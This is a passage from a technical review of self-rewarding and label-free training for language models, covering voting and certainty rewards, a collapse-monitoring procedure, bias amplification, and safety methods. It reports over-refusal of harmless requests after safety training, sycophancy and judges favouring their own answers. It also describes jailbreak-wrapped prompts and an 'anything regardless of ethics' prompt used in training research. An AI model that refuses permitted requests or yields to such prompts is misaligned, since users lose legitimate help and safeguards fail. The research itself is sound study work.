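Exchanging votes between two wordings of a question also helps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that vote accuracy on three Qwen models stayed stable with this method but dropped sharply with plain voting. Huang and colleagues reduce the large advantages that GRPO gives to rare high-reward samples. Their method shrinks positive advantages when a few samples have much higher rewards than the rest, and negative advantages when a few have much lower rewards. If one sample in eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the high-reward sample's advantage falls from 2.65 to about 0.25. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the complete method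 averaged 38.5%, only slightly above TTRL's 38.1%.

Selective internal feedback (SIF), a method from Lu and colleagues, has produced the most promising recent result for certainty rewards. Averaging self-certainty over a whole answer can hide uncertain passages. When they based the reward on only the most certain tenth of tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then fell a long way, whereas using the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain. SIF therefore sorts each answer's tokens by certainty and compares answers at several points in the ranking, from the most to the least certain tokens. One answer beats another if it is more certain at enough of these points. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others in its group, and 0 otherwise. The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks after training on MATH.

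| Model | Before | Self-certainty, best checkpoint | TTRL, best checkpoint | SIF, final checkpoint | SIF, best checkpoint | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 26.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 39.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% | 43.8% |

SIF's final checkpoint beat plain self-certainty's best checkpoint on all three models, even though only the latter used labelled validation data. This is good evidence that SIF delays the decline, but performance could still collapse later. On Qwen3-1.7B, SIF's final checkpoint was already 1.3 points below its best. SIF also beat training with true answers on both Qwen models, which suggests that the true-answer runs could have been stronger.

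### A monitoring procedure

A developer can detect abrupt failures without labels but needs a small labelled sample to detect slow ones. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this sample as on their other mathematics tests. The following procedure combines their approach with the warning signs from the other experiments:

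1. Before training, set aside about 200 labelled questions from the same source as the training data. Record the untrained model's accuracy on them with one attempt and with eight.
2. At every step, log the internal reward, the share of questions on which all samples agree, answer length, token entropy, the size of the gradient, and the KL divergence from the original model. Also log the most common final answer across different questions, and how many answers the program cannot read.
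3. Save a checkpoint and test it on the labelled questions at regular intervals. Every five steps is reasonable for a certainty reward, which may peak by step 20, and every 25 for majority voting.
4. At each test, measure single-answer accuracy, the number of right answers in any format, the share of questions solved in eight attempts, and the share of wrong answers that earn a reward.
5. Stop if accuracy falls at two tests in a row while the internal reward rises, and return to the best checkpoint.

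| Failure | Signs without labels | Signs on the labelled sample |
|---|---|---|
| Very short answers | Length drops suddenly, sometimes with very large gradients | Accuracy drops |
| Repetition | Length rises, entropy falls, and phrases recur | Accuracy drops |
| One answer to everything | Reward and KL divergence jump together, and unrelated questions get the same final answer | Reward accuracy approaches zero |
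| Slow decay | Often none beyond rising agreement | Fewer right answers, and fewer questions solved in eight attempts |
| A gain in format only | The program can read more answers | Accuracy rises, but the number of right answers in any format does not |

Any of the first three label-free signs is reason enough to pause the run and read some outputs. Falling entropy alone is not, because entropy also falls during the early gains. Entropy also doesn't always fall in a collapse. For example, the random tokens in Shafayat and colleagues' runs had very high entropy.

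Reward accuracy can also mislead. In TTRL's run on AIME 2024, reward accuracy began at 92%, although the majority vote was right on only 37% of questions. If the model then learned to give each question's majority answer every time, reward accuracy would fall to 37%, while single-answer accuracy would rise from about 13% to 37%. The decision about when to stop training should therefore be based on the accuracy of the answers.

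With 200 questions and one answer to each, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a small drop may be chance. Sampling eight answers per question and reusing the same questions makes comparisons between checkpoints more precise. The best checkpoint's score on this sample will be slightly too high because the developer used that score to choose the checkpoint. The final evaluation therefore needs different questions. For a judge reward, the sample should be answer pairs that people have ranked.

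If no labels are available, the safer choices are a small training set, labels generated by a frozen model, and a step limit fixed in advance. It is impossible to tell from the logs alone whether growing agreement is good or bad, because reward rises and entropy falls in the same way whether the model settles on the right answers or on a different wrong answer to each question.

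## Which biases a self-generated reward strengthens

An internal reward can strengthen a model's habits as well as its wrong answers. If a model judging its own answers slightly prefers long ones, training on its verdicts makes its answers longer, and flattery or a political slant can grow in the same way. Some biases grow from round to round, while others stay about as strong as in the original model, depending largely on whether the reward favours them.

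### When a bias grows

Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good, but the judge gives a small bonus, $b$, to one kind, such as answers that agree with the user. The odds of that kind then grow as the majority answer's odds do under majority voting, with $b$ in place of the reward of 1:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

With $b$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 10% to 23%, then 45%, then 69%. The share grows because training applies the same bonus repeatedly, while the judge's bias stays constant. With no bonus, the share stays at 10%. Majority-vote and certainty rewards can also increase the share without a biased judge, through sharpening.

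*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated training without a reward. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky". In each cycle, they fine-tuned the original model on text from the latest model. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first seeded model.

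Most traits held steady or faded, and only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents amplified a trait. In training on chat answers, the lucky trait grew in two runs that started from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets kept traits steady, in one experiment for 20 cycles. When a trait grew, the text usually got worse, and one of the models with the strongest lucky trait wrote almost nothing but emojis. Imitation alone therefore tends to preserve a bias, at least for traits like these.

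### Length

Length drift is the clearest example of a bias that grows over training. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the winner in a preference pair is on average a little longer than the loser, and each round of DPO trains the policy to write longer answers. Zhou and colleagues observed this in their self-rewarding baseline, which trained Mistral-7B-Instruct using only the judge reward. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

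| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Recorded answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The first round improved both the raw and the length-controlled win rate. After that, answers grew by half and the raw rate kept rising, but the length-controlled rate lost most of its earlier gain. A developer who watched only the raw rate would have thought all three rounds succeeded. The raw rate is misleading because the model that grades the benchmark, like the judge used in training, is biased towards longer answers.

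These figures show that the answers became longer, but not that the judge's preference for length became stronger. Under the formula above, answers can become longer without that preference strengthening.

One remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the judge's score before choosing a winner. SCIR lowers the logit for each answer by 0.02 per unit of length. An answer 50 units longer than the other therefore loses one point more than the other, which turns a 73% preference for it into an even split. With this model, the penalty began in the second round, and the average length of SCIR's answers went from 2,122 to 2,004 and then 2,161. On the base version of Mistral-7B, the average length was 2,083 without the penalty in the third round and 1,941 with it.

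*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* kept answer length almost constant over four rounds by choosing the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner in each pair. Like a length penalty, this rule treats every prompt alike, so it can also shorten answers that need to be long. Before choosing a penalty, a developer can use a set of human-ranked pairs to compare how often the judge picks the longer answer with how often people do, and then correct only for the difference.

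### Preference for the model's own answers

According to Yang and colleagues, several studies in 2024 found that models used as judges favoured their own outputs, and one found that self-rewarding training amplified this preference. Their survey also describes a wider problem, preference leakage, in which a judge favours models related to the one that generated the training data. Self-improvement pipelines are especially prone to this because the same family of models often writes the data and evaluates the result.

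A judge that usually prefers its own answers is not necessarily unfair, because those answers may be better. Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with another model's and picks its own 70 times. Golden labels show that its own answer really was better in 70 of the pairs, so the judge looks unbiased. Its errors can still be lopsided:

| Better answer according to golden labels | Pairs | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the other | Error rate |
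|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 70 | 58 | 12 | 17% |
| The other model's | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |

The judge made 12 mistakes in each direction, but it had far fewer chances to err in its own favour, so its error rate in that direction was more than twice as high. This gap could arise even if the judge doesn't favour its own authorship, because a misconception that led the model to write a bad answer can also lead it to approve that answer, whoever wrote it. To separate the two causes, a developer can test whether the judge is equally lenient when a different model makes the same mistake.

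*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related control on Claude Opus 4.6. The model reviewed earlier verdicts, which the prompt described either as its own or as another model's. The description changed accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points across seven kinds of bias, which is good evidence that the label "your own" had little influence on the review. The experiment does not settle whether the model favours answers written in its own style, because it varied who was said to have judged the answers, not who had written them.

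In a self-rewarding loop, one model usually writes all the candidates, so a preference for its own answers doesn't favour one candidate over another. The reward can still favour the answers most typical of the model. The risk is more direct when the loop compares answers from an older and a newer version of the policy. Roe and colleagues tested such comparisons with DPO. In every cycle, they treated the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, without using a judge.

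When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, the lucky trait and the "bliss" trait (a mystical, effusive tone) grew, and some runs reached an extreme. One late answer to a person who feared panic included the lines "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." The answers mostly remained coherent, but the sentences became very short.

The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started again from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. This is probably because a single cycle can change the policy only so much, while continuing from the last model lets the changes add up. SCIR and the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues both continue from the last model. Restarting from the original model and training it on the newest preference data is therefore worth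 testing as a safeguard, although it may lose some of the improvement from earlier rounds.

### Position and wording

A preference for the first answer in the prompt acts differently, because position is not a property of the answer. If the order is random, position bias adds noise to the labels but gives the policy nothing consistent to learn. The bias becomes systematic if the order follows a rule, such as always putting the newer model's answer first. It can also grow in a judge that trains on its own verdicts, since always choosing the first answer is an easy way to make verdicts agree.

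Asking a judge to compare each pair of answers in both orders reveals position bias. Suppose a judge chooses by position alone on 20% of pairs and is right 80% of the time on the rest. If the order is random, 74% of its labels are correct. When the answers are swapped, its verdict changes on the 20% it judged by position, so a program can drop those pairs. Of the remaining labels, 80% are correct.

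Bias from the judge prompt's wording is harder to correct because every answer is judged with the same rubric. If one phrasing favours confident or heavily formatted answers, that preference applies throughout the training set, and the policy can learn it. Yang and colleagues report that small changes in the scoring format or the criteria lead to inconsistent verdicts, and that models often fail to give complementary answers to opposite questions. Asking which answer is worse, as well as which is better, is therefore an easy way to test a judge's consistency. Averaging over several prompts, as SCIR does, reduces the influence of any single phrasing. In SCIR's ablation, using one judge prompt also made answers slightly longer, averaging 2,039 instead of 1,941.

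Yin and colleagues tried to correct the judge's reasoning directly, using two methods that require no training. In the first, they warned the judge in the prompt about a particular bias before it decided. In the second, self-debiasing, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for bias and then decided again. The position row of the table shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The other rows show how often the judge picked the correct answer when the wrong one was longer or cited invented authorities.

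| Bias and judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| Position, gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Position, Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Length, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Length, Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Authority, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Authority, Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

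Self-debiasing improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, all except position bias in gpt-oss-120b. Warnings worked better than self-debiasing against invented authorities. Of the 106 such cases that Claude Opus 4.6 initially got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. The reviewing step often identified a citation as false but still approved the verdict because the answer was relevant to the question.

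The review works better when the instruction names the bias. When told to look for any systematic bias, Claude scored 94.8% on the length test, barely above its score with the ordinary prompt. The review also requires extra passes for every judgement. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, and Yin and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores. A judge that is better at the start of training may still have weaknesses that a policy learns to exploit.

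### Political slant and stereotypes

The survey by Yang and colleagues cites one experiment as evidence that political bias intensifies over repeated training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, began with 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the real articles.
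2. For each article, the model continued the headline and then each 64-token block of the text. Joining the continuations produced one synthetic article.
3. They fine-tuned the next model on the 1,518 synthetic articles.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 for ten generations.

A separate classifier labelled each synthetic article as left, centre or right. Of the articles the original GPT-2 produced, 46.8% were right-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced real articles raised this share to 53.7%, and it reached 67.6% in the sixth generation before levelling off. The share of centrist articles stayed near 35%, so almost no left-leaning articles remained.

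For example, one original article criticised Donald Trump's position on immigration. By the fourth generation, the synthetic version mostly praised Trump's personal qualities and used "illegal immigrants" instead of the original's "undocumented immigrant".

This slant grew in an experiment that used no internal reward, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-rewarding. In the main set-up, the model always generated its most likely next token, which is a form of sharpening and would tend to remove minority views. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the slant also grew with two other ways of generating text. The classifier was trained on real news, and the synthetic text was largely incoherent by the tenth generation, so the classifier's later labels are less reliable. As the text deteriorated, the model gave it higher and higher probability, so a certainty reward would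 have risen.

Keeping a random 10% of the real articles in every round limited the slant when training began with balanced articles. When training began with only centrist articles, the centrist share still grew. Real articles pull a model towards their own slant, so they help only if the developer has chosen a suitable mix. The published version of *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also reports simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error. Preventing the general decline in text quality is therefore not enough to stop the slant from growing.

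*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) followed political tweets through repeated training and found that their slant could shrink, grow or reverse, depending on the slant of the human data. The share of politically neutral tweets rose, which suggests that the models drifted away from strong statements.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested for gender stereotypes by retraining Qwen2.5-0.5B on its own text and measuring the gap between women and men in how often the model correctly identified their occupations from short biographies. The gap stayed between roughly 11 and 13 points when the training text was human-written, but with synthetic text it generally grew before the model's MMLU score fell significantly. A general benchmark would have revealed the problem too late, so a developer who cares about a particular group difference has to measure it directly.

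### Features that stand out more than truth

A bias can also enter when a model labels a dataset, because its labels may not separate true from false. Canavan and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They compared prompting with and without examples, bootstrapping, CCS, and a similar probe that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the hidden states for "true" and "false" differ most. They also trained a probe on an easy labelled task, judging which thing is larger, and applied it to the harder tasks.

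In the first experiment, the 8B model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. Canavan and colleagues added a distracting feature to one solution, chosen at random. In the sycophancy version, the prompt said "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion probably had a larger effect because it stands out to the model more than punctuation or tense does.

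The next test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels followed political leaning, as they should. But nearly every method's labels still matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. The result was similar for comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

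This is worse than a drop in accuracy because a reward model trained on such labels would penalise one political side while its developer believed it was penalising falsehoods. The labels might also be highly mutually consistent, so they could get a high ICM score.

### Training data that is almost all safe

Most tests of unsupervised labelling use datasets with about as many true items as false ones, but someone looking for malicious code will usually have thousands of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues imitated this imbalance with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training set and measured each method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing scores 0.5.

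When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only the probe trained on the easy task scored above 0.75. It never used that training set, so the set's composition could not affect it. The probe scored 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model, where CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data.

Even with balanced data, results were weak. In a post about the same experiments, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak results to salient features such as answer length. The data may also have made the task easier than it should be, because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore gain points by recognising the weaker model's style.

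Label imbalance in the training set did not always hurt performance. On GSM8K, CCS and the PCA probe did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but considerably worse when every one was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both cases to hurt performance, because subtracting the average hidden states should remove the information about truth if all the items have the same label. They call the good result with wrong solutions surprising and do not explain it.

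### Confidence about matters of opinion

Some claims have no correct label. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in the middle. To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in an even mixture of the two kinds came from the mathematics scores, $G$, instead of the political scores, $P$:

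$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

Suppose half of the mathematics scores are 1 and half are −1. If every political opinion scores 0, the result is 100%. If the opinions split evenly between 1 and −1, the result is 50%, because the method's confidence is as high for political opinions as for mathematics. If every opinion scores 3, the result is 18%, because the method has mainly learned to distinguish political opinions from mathematics.

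No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. Some had learned to separate the two subjects. Others treated opinions as facts, and the post reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Bootstrapping feeds each round's labels into the next prompt, so the slant may have grown over successive rounds, but the post gives no figures for individual rounds.

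### Two remedies that partly work

Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA directions, in the hope that another probe might capture the right feature if the most salient one was wrong. The version without labels keeps a probe's predictions if they match the current group's on more than half of the items, and reverses them otherwise. Its weakness is that the group can converge on a salient feature just as a single probe can.

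Their other remedy adds labels from the easy task. One version trains a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Another gives more weight to the probes in an ensemble that do well on the easy task. With their settings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance. The easy labels can rule out a feature such as political leaning, unless that feature also helps with the easy task.

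When the prompt asked for factual accuracy, only ensembles of PCA probes produced labels that did not follow political leaning. They did not solve the corresponding problem with toxic comments, and no method did well on all the tests. A different way of normalising the hidden states, designed to handle distracting features, did not appreciably help when the distracting feature was the professor's opinion.

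The experiments did not include any method that fine-tunes the model, so they did not test self-rewarding or ICM followed by fine-tuning. They also mixed arithmetic with politics, which is unrealistic and made it easy for some methods to sort items by subject. However, the unsupervised probes had help that a real application would lack, since Canavan and colleagues used golden labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true". The results show that these biases enter a model's labels. They do not show a bias growing, except perhaps for bootstrapping on political opinions, because nobody trained a model on the labels and repeated the process.

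Canavan and colleagues suggest handling imbalanced data by using a rough classifier, such as the model's answers when it is given no examples, to select a more balanced training set. They have not tested this, and they note that a salient feature could mislead this classifier too.

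## Results on values and safety

Most experiments with internal rewards test mathematics or general helpfulness. Fewer test harmlessness, honesty and moral judgement, and their results are harder to interpret because the golden labels record a particular group's judgements. A model that matches those labels has learned to predict these judgements, which may not be good.

### Moral judgements labelled with ICM

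Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B, using two benchmarks of moral judgement. They took 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. They also took 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS, which has short scenarios grouped by moral framework.

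On Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time with every model. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 8B did barely better than chance and Llama 70B reached about 75%. ICM also beat the chat versions of the models, even when their prompts included many human-labelled examples. On ETHICS, the gains varied by ethical framework. The table shows the base model's accuracy without examples, followed by ICM's.

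| Part of ETHICS | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% → 86% | 67% → 96% | – |
| Duties and justice | about 58% → 80% | – | under 80% → 94% |
| Utilitarianism | 52% → 60% | 49% → 60% | 76% → 82% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. Their sample item makes this doubtful, because answering it depends more on guessing the annotators' tastes than on adding up anyone's welfare. The task is to pick the more pleasant of two afternoons with a younger brother, one in which he giggled at hide-and-seek and one in which the game tired him out enough to nap.

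Fine-tuning on ICM's labels slightly outperformed fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models on Norm Bank, and roughly matched it on most of ETHICS. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels because, according to the paper, the human-label runs started from chat models and the ICM runs from base models. The paper also doesn't specify which logical rules ICM applied to the moral claims. This omission matters because ICM's rule for TruthfulQA turned out to contain golden labels.

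The benchmarks mostly test moral questions on which people agree. ETHICS relied on English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and excludes ambiguous items. The results are so far good evidence that base models have learned the common judgement in clear cases. They provide little evidence about contested questions, on which Canavan and colleagues found that unsupervised methods were overconfident.

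In a further experiment to train a policy, ICM labelled 4,000 Norm Bank items, and a Mistral reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest of the roughly 199,000 items. The final reward model was right 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, slightly less often than one trained on human labels. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons with the policy trained with the human-label reward model. The less accurate reward model produced the clearly better policy, which is odd, and the paper does not specify who or what judged the comparisons. The version published at a 2026 conference omits the experiment.

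### Fewer social-bias errors, measured against an unusual key

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm the same rights for everyone. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 claims, such as "poor people have the right to own property". The base models were wrong on 11.97% of claims on average, the chat models on 9.85%, and ICM on 4.1%. ICM cut errors by more than 60% for categories such as race and socioeconomic status, and helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

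Some of this improvement probably comes from ICM's design. If most claims about a group's right to own property are labeled True, True is also the most predictable label for claims about the remaining groups. Searching for mutually predictable labels therefore evens out the differences between groups that the benchmark counts as bias. If the majority label were wrong, the search would still even out these differences, and the model would then deny the right to every group.

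Another problem is that the answer key counts only answers that affirm a right as correct, even in the set of claims that describes the world as it is. Marking "people from North Korea have the right to leave any country" as False may reflect North Korean law, but the benchmark counts it as bias. The other set of claims describes what people *should* have, and all the models made far fewer errors on it. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned human aspirations against bias, but it could also mean that models distinguish between how the world is and how it ought to be.

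In the "should" version, the correct label for every claim is True, so a method that labelled everything True would get a perfect score. ICM tends to give every item the same label when no rule prevents it. In the version about the current world, seven of the 38 statements are reversed, for example "are held in slavery or servitude", so labelling everything True would give an 18% error rate. A low error rate on this version is therefore better evidence that the labels depend on what the claims mean.

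### Training a model to ignore a misleading prompt

A model may answer a question correctly when asked directly but change its answer when the user suggests a wrong one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) treats this as a failure of self-consistency between two versions of a prompt. The clean version $x$ contains only the request, and the wrapped version $x'$ adds the user's opinion or text meant to bypass the model's safety training. Unlike a majority vote, the method specifies in advance which of two conflicting answers to trust.

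Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method that they build on, works as follows:

1. The model answers the clean prompt, and this answer becomes the target $y$.
2. The program pairs the target with the wrapped prompt.
3. One pass of ordinary fine-tuning minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x')$, so the model learns to give its clean answer despite the added text.

Their own method, activation consistency training (ACT), matches the network's internal activations instead of its words. It minimises the average squared difference

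$$\big\|h_{\theta}(x') - h_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h_\theta$ is the activation at a given layer and token, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The average covers all layers but only the tokens at the end that the two prompts share.

To test for sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to MMLU questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer. The DPO runs used the model's answer to the original question as the preferred response and its answer to the question with the suggestion as the rejected one.

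| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

BCT made every model less sycophantic and changed accuracy on the ordinary questions by less than two points. The improvement was smallest on Gemini, the strongest model, which already resisted most suggestions. DPO made Gemini considerably more sycophantic, although the DPO pairs contained the same clean answers that BCT used as targets.

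Using targets from the current model also mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With self-generated targets, a developer who changes the model's guidelines can also simply generate new targets.

The safety data includes only prompts that the model refused in clean form but answered when wrapped, with 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The next table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two rows show how often it complied with wrapped harmful requests, and the other two show how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful.

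| Test | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 3.5% |
| Harmful, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| Harmless, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% | 83.7% |
| Harmless, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 63.8% |

BCT stopped nearly all the harmful answers on ClearHarm, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. These requests are deliberately borderline, so refusals in ordinary use should be much rarer. The increase in unnecessary refusals also varied between models. BCT reduced Gemma 3 27B's compliance on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%, and it answered as many XSTest requests as before. Irpan and colleagues expect adding examples of harmless requests to the training data to reduce the unnecessary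 refusals, but they did not test this. The evaluation recorded only whether the model refused, so it would not detect answers that had become less useful.

This is the strongest result for self-consistency on a safety problem, but it depends on choices made by people rather than by majority vote. People decided which parts of a prompt should not affect the answer, wrote the wrapped versions, and filtered out cases in which the clean answer was already unsafe. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that without this filter, the same training could make a model consistently unsafe. The method only extends a model's existing good behaviour to more prompts.

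### Scoring an answer under opposing instructions

Where the model has no reliable clean answer, a developer can describe the desired value in words and measure how the description changes an answer's probability. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, introduced a method of this kind, called DLMA. It uses two opposing prompts. For harmlessness, the positive prompt $c_+$ tells the model to follow strict ethical guidelines, and the negative prompt $c_-$ tells it that it can generate anything regardless of ethics. The model writes $y_1$ under the first prompt and $y_2$ under the second, and scores the pair with

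$$R = \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid c_+, x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid c_-, x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid c_+, x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid c_-, x)}$$

This score resembles the difference between two implicit rewards, except that it compares one model under two prompts instead of two models. Suppose $y_1$ has a log-probability of −40 under the positive prompt and −52 under the negative one, and $y_2$ has −35 and −33. The score is 12 − (−2), or 14, in favour of $y_1$. A modified DPO loss then trains the model towards a wider gap between the answers when the score is higher.

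With Llama 2 7B, the score agreed with human judgements on 79.4% of the pairs the model had written this way, compared with 56.8% when the model was asked to judge them. On pairs from an existing safety dataset, the score agreed with human judgements on only 51.0%, which is no better than guessing.

The mathematics suggests why. Averaged over pairs written under the two prompts, the score equals

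$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid c_+,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid c_-,x)\big] + \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid c_-,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid c_+,x)\big]$$

which is never negative, whatever the prompts are about. To a large extent, the score therefore detects which prompt produced which answer. It labels pairs correctly when the positive prompt usually leads to the better answer, and existing pairs offer no such clue. The size of the score does carry some extra information. On one safety dataset, GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's answer in 35% of pairs with scores between 0 and 10, and in 80% of those with scores above 30.

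When GPT-4 compared answers on that dataset, the trained model beat the original 55% of the time and lost 8%. It nearly tied with a model trained by RLHF on human preferences, winning 40% and losing 38%. An ablation showed that most of the benefit came from writing the answers under opposing prompts, and less came from the score.

### Learning from a copy that has read the rules

Several methods from 2026 keep the positive prompt and drop the negative one. A copy of the model, the teacher, has a written safety policy or constitution $c$ in its prompt, and the policy being trained does not. The policy writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

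$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid c, x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid c, x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

In effect, training rewards answers that are more probable with the rules in the prompt than without them. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes evaluating the prompt text by the share of unsafe answers it turns into safe ones. Training with text chosen this way preserved reasoning ability better than imitating prewritten safe answers, especially in small models.

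*PolicyAlign* (2026) favours the direction of the divergence that discourages any answer the teacher would rarely give, because this helps to exclude unsafe answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found that it also excludes many good ones. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, and compared its answers with the original model's, using a win rate where 50% means no change.

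| Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with a constitution | 64.5% | 25.0% |
| The same, with a term that protects variety | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GRPO with an external reward | 63.8% | 50.7% |

The constitution made the teacher's answers short and cautious, and training strengthened that tendency. When a user asked how circus elephants are trained, the original model described the methods and condemned them as abusive, while the trained model began by declining to help. The model had learned both the rules and the caution that came with them. GRPO looks better in the table, but on another test the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 95.0% to 51.8%.

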